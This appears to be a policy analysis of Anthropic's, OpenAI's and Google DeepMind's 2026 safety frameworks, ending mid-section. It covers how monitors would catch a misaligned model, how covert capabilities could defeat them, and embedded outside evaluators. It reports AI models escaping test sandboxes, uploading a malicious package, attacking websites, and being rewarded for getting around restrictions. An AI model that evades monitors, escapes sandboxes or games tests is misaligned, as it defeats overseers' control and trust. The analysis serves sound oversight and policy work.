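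The fourth reason is in tension with Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which the company declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong case against sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The company also warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, which could make much of the key evidence suspect.

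**Context-dependent misalignment.** The evidence here is similar but weaker, because a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, which it doesn't think current models can do. This argument will weaken as models get better at long tasks.

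Anthropic's main argument that it would stop a misaligned model has four steps: the model would probably try to cause harm more than once, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then act before the harm became catastrophic.

If each attempt has a 60% chance of happening somewhere monitored, and the monitor catches half of the attempts it covers, the chance of catching any one attempt is 30%, but the chance of catching at least one out of ten is 97%. The 97% figure assumes that attempts are independent; if all ten use a route the monitors don't cover, Anthropic catches none of them.

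Repeated attempts also offer little reassurance when the first success does irreversible damage, as when a model copies its weights to an outside computer. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop such a model before it did serious harm. It considers quiet underperformance unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It also thinks customers' use of its models is less dangerous than its own, because there is probably less of it and customers use the models more conservatively.

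The report makes a weaker claim about pervasive misalignment, in which a model works against Anthropic almost everywhere. Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent such a model from causing a catastrophe. The low overall rating therefore depends mostly on no such model existing.

### What happens if the claims fail together

The example below combines the three kinds of risk using made-up probabilities. The middle column applies if Anthropic is right about covert capabilities, and the last column applies if it is wrong. The report gives no rating for harm from pervasive misalignment, so the example treats failed mitigation of that risk as always leading to catastrophe.

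| Kind of misalignment | Weak covert capabilities | Strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 100% × 1% × 80% = 0.8% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1% × 30% = 0.3% | 5% × 90% = 4.5% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 3% × 10% = 0.3% | 10% × 80% = 8% |
| Approximate total | 0.7% | 13.3% |

Someone certain of the claim about covert capabilities would put the total at 0.7%, while someone 90% sure of it would get 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 13.3%, or about 2%, which is nearly three times as high. About two-thirds of that 2% comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false.

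A model with strong covert capabilities would defeat several protections at once. It could pass the alignment tests, leave nothing suspicious for Anthropic to find, and avoid the monitors. Multiplying the protections' small chances of failure justifies a very low risk estimate only if each protection can still work when another has failed. The evidence on covert capabilities is therefore the most useful thing for a reviewer to check.

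### Isolation, monitoring and internal use

The argument about mitigation depends on Anthropic knowing where its models run and what monitors them. Its policy is less specific about this than OpenAI's recent rules. For misalignment, Anthropic promises only to report on its models and how it monitors them. It recommends that the whole industry consider dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can access, reviewing code for sabotage and monitoring internal use.

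Anthropic promises more for models that can automate or greatly accelerate research. Under a goal called "eyes on everything", it will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them. The search should pick up security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data or processes that conflict with Claude's constitution. This could catch a problem during training, before a finished model exists to test.

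Security for model weights has to address two of the eight pathways as well as human thieves. Unlike a thief, who has to get in from outside, a model that does research at Anthropic already works inside the company's systems and may have legitimate access to some of them. Measures such as limiting how fast data can leave the network help against both, but they do less against an unauthorised copy that stays inside the network.

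OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment test before internal use, but Anthropic's policy has no such requirement. Anthropic assesses internal models in its Risk Reports, and the inclusion of Model 2 is a strength of the August report. But the report came out a month after its cut-off date, so for a model that staff are already using, it serves more as a description of the risk than as a check before use.

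Anthropic has also had trouble isolating its tests. It searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

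The same outside partner had built all the test environments involved, which had accidentally misled the models about their situation. The Next Web calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. That describes the cause fairly, but it also means that Anthropic's isolation depended on a supplier's, so a developer that checks its own sandboxes carefully can still lose control of a model in a sandbox built by someone else.

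The Risk Report has more admissions of this kind. Constantin considers the most serious to be that Anthropic's bioweapon filters lapsed for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic published its February Risk Report during the lapse. The lapse concerned misuse, but it also matters for misalignment because it shows that Anthropic can be wrong for months about where a safeguard is running.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these documents but changed his mind. He found some of the disclosures alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. His favourable view assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

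### What outside reviewers found

Only someone who has read the unredacted report can check that assumption. METR read it, although Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review in August, because the company did not think any of its models had crossed the automated-research threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report, which differ in an important way on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

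METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public version described this as "less than two", but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to two, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Readers with only the public version could not have noticed this. The criticism does not concern the misalignment argument.

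METR's reviews of Anthropic's earlier reports had been mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR was harsher in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report. It did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low, though that conclusion could still have been right.

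Anthropic was rating the risk low or very low during these reviews, so it could accept criticism with little consequence. It is much less clear how the process would work if a reviewer thought the risk was high and a major release depended on the reviewer's conclusion. Anthropic would then have a stronger reason to choose a friendly reviewer, so it matters that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and approve the reviewer.

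### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Reviewing a finished report has a basic weakness, because the company decides what evidence goes into it. Testing a finished model has a similar weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and an outsider who tests only the finished model can't find out whether the monitors cover every internal use or what staff do when they receive an alert.

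METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, based on a pilot in February and March 2026, took a step in this direction by assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team publishes its own risk assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

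Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses outside evaluators. It wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions. They must understand how tests go wrong and be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also refuses payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

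The first published result of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

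This is a better reason to redact than embarrassment, and arguably a safety reason too, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the race that Anthropic fears. But the redactions removed most of the best evidence, even though the ground for them was narrow. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

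Readers therefore now have to trust METR's judgement rather than Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. METR also needs Anthropic's continued cooperation to do this work.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. In October it was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would be especially helpful when material is redacted, because a second team could run the same test without the first team's confidential notes.

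### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement covers a defined subject, and OpenAI grants access according to what that subject requires.

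Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning attempts by models to defeat their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to check whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question is close to Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, so the answer could also help people judge that kind of argument.

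METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and the monitors' reports. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover other runs. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would evaluate the monitors.

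Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment after training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking among the behaviours the lab wants those tests to capture. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
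|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Six people with employee-like access | Own reports; no veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months, with access limited by subject | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misalignment in one large training run, then probably monitoring | Checkpoints and records from that run | Own findings, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidentiality and timing |
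| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | On site for six weeks | Findings for OpenAI and the public, under the same rules |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent audit, because it writes mainly for the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the role to contract work but welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

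The publication rules are most detailed for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and list questions it could not assess.

Under another rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an OpenAI engineer might tell an assessor that colleagues saw an alert and let a test continue, as happened in June. If the records are unclear and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that is hardest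 to get from documents.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees. He points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He still thinks all this is good news, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody had forced it to act.

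The criticism about scope seems right. An evaluator with a fixed subject can investigate it deeply, but July's failures were spread across a package service, a testing team, a training run and an on-call rota. An evaluator free to follow the evidence across all four would have had a better chance of connecting the failures. METR's team at Anthropic comes closer to having that freedom. OpenAI, however, has four organisations using different methods, so one evaluator's blind spot or friendly relationship with the company matters less.

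OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the four agreements. Apollo's work will last four months, and OpenAI will probably release another major model in that time, judging by its recent schedule.

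## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

METR estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of two in Anthropic's policy. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its initial public offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models.

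The threshold is meant to warn of a feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test and secure it.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the pace of AI progress has doubled or that Anthropic expects it to. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

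A doubled pace means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The new pace has to be double each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. The other is the fastest pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

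Anthropic narrowed this definition twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double, and called the change a clarification.

The July revision excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Such a case would count under the policy only once AI could replace every researcher, even if AI were already doing most of the research and staff understood less and less of it.

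### From faster coding to faster progress

In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a hypothetical research project, that increase could speed up the work as a whole by much less, possibly by less than a factor of two.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Analysing results | 2 weeks | 1 week |
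| Waiting for training runs | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 5.5 weeks |

Coding is eight times faster and analysis twice as fast, but the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would take five weeks, exactly twice as fast as before.

Progress also depends on computing power, which faster research does not increase. In Anthropic's example, algorithms improve threefold in a normal year. If they improved 1.8 times as fast, the yearly gain would be about 7.4-fold. Multiplied by the usual tripling of computing power, that gives about 22-fold progress, or 1.4 years of normal progress in one year. To reach 81-fold progress, or two normal years' worth, with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is triple their normal pace.

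The real gap could be larger or smaller. Eight times as much code may not be eight times as much useful work. But a model that chooses experiments well could reduce the number of training runs, and the example assumes that it can't.

### Why a doubling is hard to measure

Overall AI capability has no agreed unit, so Anthropic has to infer the pace of progress from benchmarks and other indicators. It then has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

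The choice of baseline can decide whether the threshold is met. Suppose progress ran at a pace of 1 until 2024, rose to 1.5 in 2025, and has now reached 2.4. The pace has more than doubled since 2024 but is only 1.6 times that of 2025. Whether 2025 belongs in the baseline depends on what caused that year's acceleration. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August Risk Report that the acceleration was mostly caused by something other than AI. That would put 2025 in the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach, provided the 2025 pace lasted long enough to count. But Anthropic also thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend, so AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of other causes.

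The evidence also arrives late, because by the time benchmarks show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is over. This delay is a good reason for the policy to count expected as well as observed acceleration, but it means the decision can depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

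### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to begin the process of selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it amended the filing to add that this had already happened. It also wrote that, based on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models, it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

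In the same amendment, Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic was considering a policy change to keep people in control of development, but had not published one a month later.

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November. Zinner compared the versions and found that Anthropic no longer said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It now said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications.

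Anthropic's newest released model is Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the pace of improvement across several models, including some that Anthropic hasn't finished. Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and Mythos 5.2 puts the current pace at 17. If Anthropic expects its next models to raise the pace to 22, it can say that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold but that the company has.

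It is much harder to tell whether the determination is correct. METR's published assessment omits Anthropic's forecasts for future models because Anthropic redacted them. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. That supports the claim that Anthropic was close to the threshold in the summer, but it cannot confirm a forecast.

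IT之家 also mentions the suspicion that such a claim is partly advertising, since a company selling shares benefits if investors think it is about to build self-improving AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. But companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks early, because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. Both incentives encourage a company to say the threshold is near, so METR's numbers are better evidence than the filing.

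### What the policy requires at the threshold

At the threshold, Anthropic's own plan consists of its projects on security, internal monitoring, alignment assessment and red-teaming, plus externally reviewed Risk Reports on the projects' progress. The plan does not include a pause. By the time of the determination, Anthropic had already declared its red-teaming goal complete and retired its alignment goal.

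It is also unclear whether an outside review is already required. The rule on heavily redacted Risk Reports depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, but Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and did not name a model. Anthropic will have to address this in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

The two delay rules also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but their conditions about competitors look hard to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a lead. Strong evidence that every close competitor is safe also seems unlikely, since OpenAI had to halt its training in September after an agent got online.

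Under the 2025 policy, uncertainty like that about Mythos 5.2 led to stronger safeguards, but Anthropic can now release the model while calling its assessment uncertain.

### What Anthropic paused

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Eadicicco report three of these steps that slow the company down.

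| Step | What it holds back | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new advanced models | While safety and security measures catch up |
| Training delay | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model that "advances the frontier" in research to improve later models | 14 days after training each one |

The release pause is therefore narrower than a pause in AI development. It does not withdraw models that customers already have, and does not stop Anthropic from training new ones or using them internally. The word "general" may also let Anthropic give selected customers access to new models. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

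The policy did not require any of these steps. Its plans for the threshold do not include a pause, and the two rules that can force a delay probably did not apply. It says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which allows a pause but does not require one. Amodei presents the steps as voluntary. He says the training delay is meant to gain time, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

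The release pause also does little about the danger that the threshold describes, because that danger comes from AI speeding up research inside the company, which can continue during the pause. The training delay and the waiting period are more relevant, but the waiting period is short. If Anthropic trained a frontier model every three months, its researchers would be without the newest one about 15% of the time, and they could still use its predecessor.

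These steps still went further than Anthropic had suggested a month earlier. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also had strong financial reasons to keep going, including $895.4 billion in computing commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But new shareholders would struggle to force an end to the pause, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board and a special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

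### Whether a company should slow down alone

Before any of this, the Future of Life Institute had criticized Anthropic in its July 2026 index, listing it among the companies that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally. In February, an Anthropic executive had explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

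Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But the company chose the length of the delay, and a voluntary delay does not replace the pledge whose loss the institute criticised.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks delays on this scale are far too short. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US does not have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. He would have it resume, slowly, only if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

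Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Lifland does not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping the research. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

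### Limits that every company would share

Anthropic has preferred a coordinated slowdown for some time. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June the company wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for one in case models began building their own successors. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower capability improvements so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The five principles he proposed in November included a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and government pacing of the most advanced AI.

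OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

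Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The model assigns a probability to each word in a text (strictly, each token) given the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely words.

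Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that a company can calculate during pre-training, before the model has learned to act as an agent. But models are already better than people at predicting the next word, so perplexity does not directly show how far a model exceeds people at research or hacking. Companies would still have to agree on what each score meant.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models can predict text equally well while one is much better at using tools. A company could also make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at programming.

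Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. If he is right, the limit could increase one of the risks it is meant to control. OpenAI's research model was rewarded during reinforcement learning for getting around restrictions, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

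## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it doesn't specify a number, unlike Anthropic's factor of two. This version came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July. Google's safety report on a model released in October uses a type of threshold introduced in version 3.1, so the company does not seem to have moved away from that version.

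### Critical and tracked levels

Despite their name, Critical Capability Levels, which mark a potential for severe harm, are closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google added these levels to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated when version 3.1 came out.

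The table paraphrases the levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The security levels run from 2+ to 4, and a higher number means stronger protection for the model's weights.

| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None given |
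| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None given |
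| AI research and misalignment | Critical: acceleration | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical: automation | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

Google tracks more kinds of misuse than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has kept both manipulation and nuclear weapons. But it never says how much harm counts as severe. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing in a personal capacity, objects that the two weapons levels differ only in the unexplained words "significant" and "severe".

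The phrase "expected harm" adds to the difficulty. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack from 1% to 3%. The attack would be severe, but the expected harm rises by only $2 billion a year. Google could reasonably decide either that this model reaches the cyber level or that it doesn't.

### From a warning to a release

A model reaches the cyber level if it provides enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI.

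Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs early-warning evaluations, which test the particular attacks it is worried about. It compares the results and expert opinion with an alert threshold set slightly below the Critical Capability Level. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the Critical Capability Level before Google's next complete assessment.

For the alert to come in time, the gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level has to be at least as large as the improvement between assessments. Suppose a score of 70 on a set of hacking tests would indicate the critical level, and models gain 10 points between assessments. An alert at 60 is early enough. If models start to gain 20 points, one could score 59 without setting off the alert, and its successor could score 79. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold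 if progress gets too fast for the gap.

According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the alert threshold. Google kept its mitigations in place.

After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the full level and draw up a response plan, which is usually to apply safeguards. If they find the risk acceptable and the model still far from the level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when the test has become too easy for current models, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by making future alerts less likely.

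If the model reaches the cyber level, staff build safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on who the users are, then try to break those safeguards. They estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable, and incidents after release can prompt a reassessment of the risk.

Google does a lighter check on later versions of a model after each round of post-training (the training that follows pre-training), and repeats the full assessment only if the new version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for release. Unlike the fixed intervals Google used in 2024, this rule can catch a sudden improvement whatever its cause. However, the lighter check relies partly on general benchmarks, which may miss an improvement that is mainly in a dangerous capability.

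### What Google accepts

Google treats a model that reaches none of the framework's critical capability levels as an acceptable risk. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, Google could therefore accept the model without any further argument that it is safe.

When a model reaches a misuse level, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. If another company's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it lowers its requirements because of a rival, but Google's framework has no such condition.

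Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It lists the conditions under which development may continue, but not what it will do if a model doesn't meet them. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that development must halt when a model reaches the Critical level.

### Security that depends on competitors

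The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for level 2+, which Google added. It extends RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Possible measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a response team on call around the clock. Earlier versions of the framework recommended level 2 for misuse.

Google stops at security level 2+ for weapons because it thinks the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument is weak because a more skilled thief could steal the weights and then publish or sell them. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage enough that stronger security isn't worth the harm to innovation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more worried after the December test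 results for OpenAI's models.

Google believes that all its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole industry adopts them. It stresses this most for level 4, meant for models that can automate AI research, which it says the field must take on as a whole. Google can also accept a lower level than it recommends if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

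This argument has some merit when several companies have equally dangerous models. Suppose five do, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance that at least one set is stolen is 41%. If only Google cuts its chance to 1%, the total falls to 35%, but if all five do, it falls to about 5%. The argument is much weaker when Google is ahead. If only Google has such a model, better security cuts the total risk from 10% to 1%, whatever other companies do.

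Google does not make its safeguards on use depend on the rest of the industry in this way, although competitors' models can affect how strong those safeguards need to be.

### Misalignment and AI research as one risk

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still treated misalignment as an "exploratory" part of the framework, but version 3.1 of the framework merges it with AI research. Flynn and colleagues explain that the two overlap because a model that can speed up AI research may also act in ways nobody directed, and companies are likely to use such models in their own development work.

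The first level in the merged domain is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Google must then periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable.

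*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this definition notably vague and points out that Google does not say which tests would decide whether a model meets it. The wording is cautious, since doubt about a model counts towards its reaching the level. But because Google names no tests, it also decides how thoroughly to test a model before ruling the danger out. Oddly, Google puts models that might significantly undermine human control in the lesser category of harm, for which it requires neither an alert threshold nor a safety case.

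Google may accept the risk at this level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the dangerous inclinations. That judgement depends largely on alignment tests, but a model at this level may understand its situation well enough to recognise when it is being tested.

The two research levels above it are critical levels. Google can judge them using both tests and evidence of how much its models speed up its own work. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than Google to get dangerous biology out of a model, but are unlikely to try much harder to get AI research out of it. This is a good argument, and it means the lower-bound problem is less serious for AI research than for other domains.

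A bigger problem is that Google can confirm the acceleration level only after the use that causes the danger, because the level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress. An alert threshold could give earlier notice if Google sets it low enough. The automation level describes an ability rather than a result, so testers could in principle detect it before anyone uses the model that way, although "any team" could mean one team or every team.

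### What the framework requires inside Google

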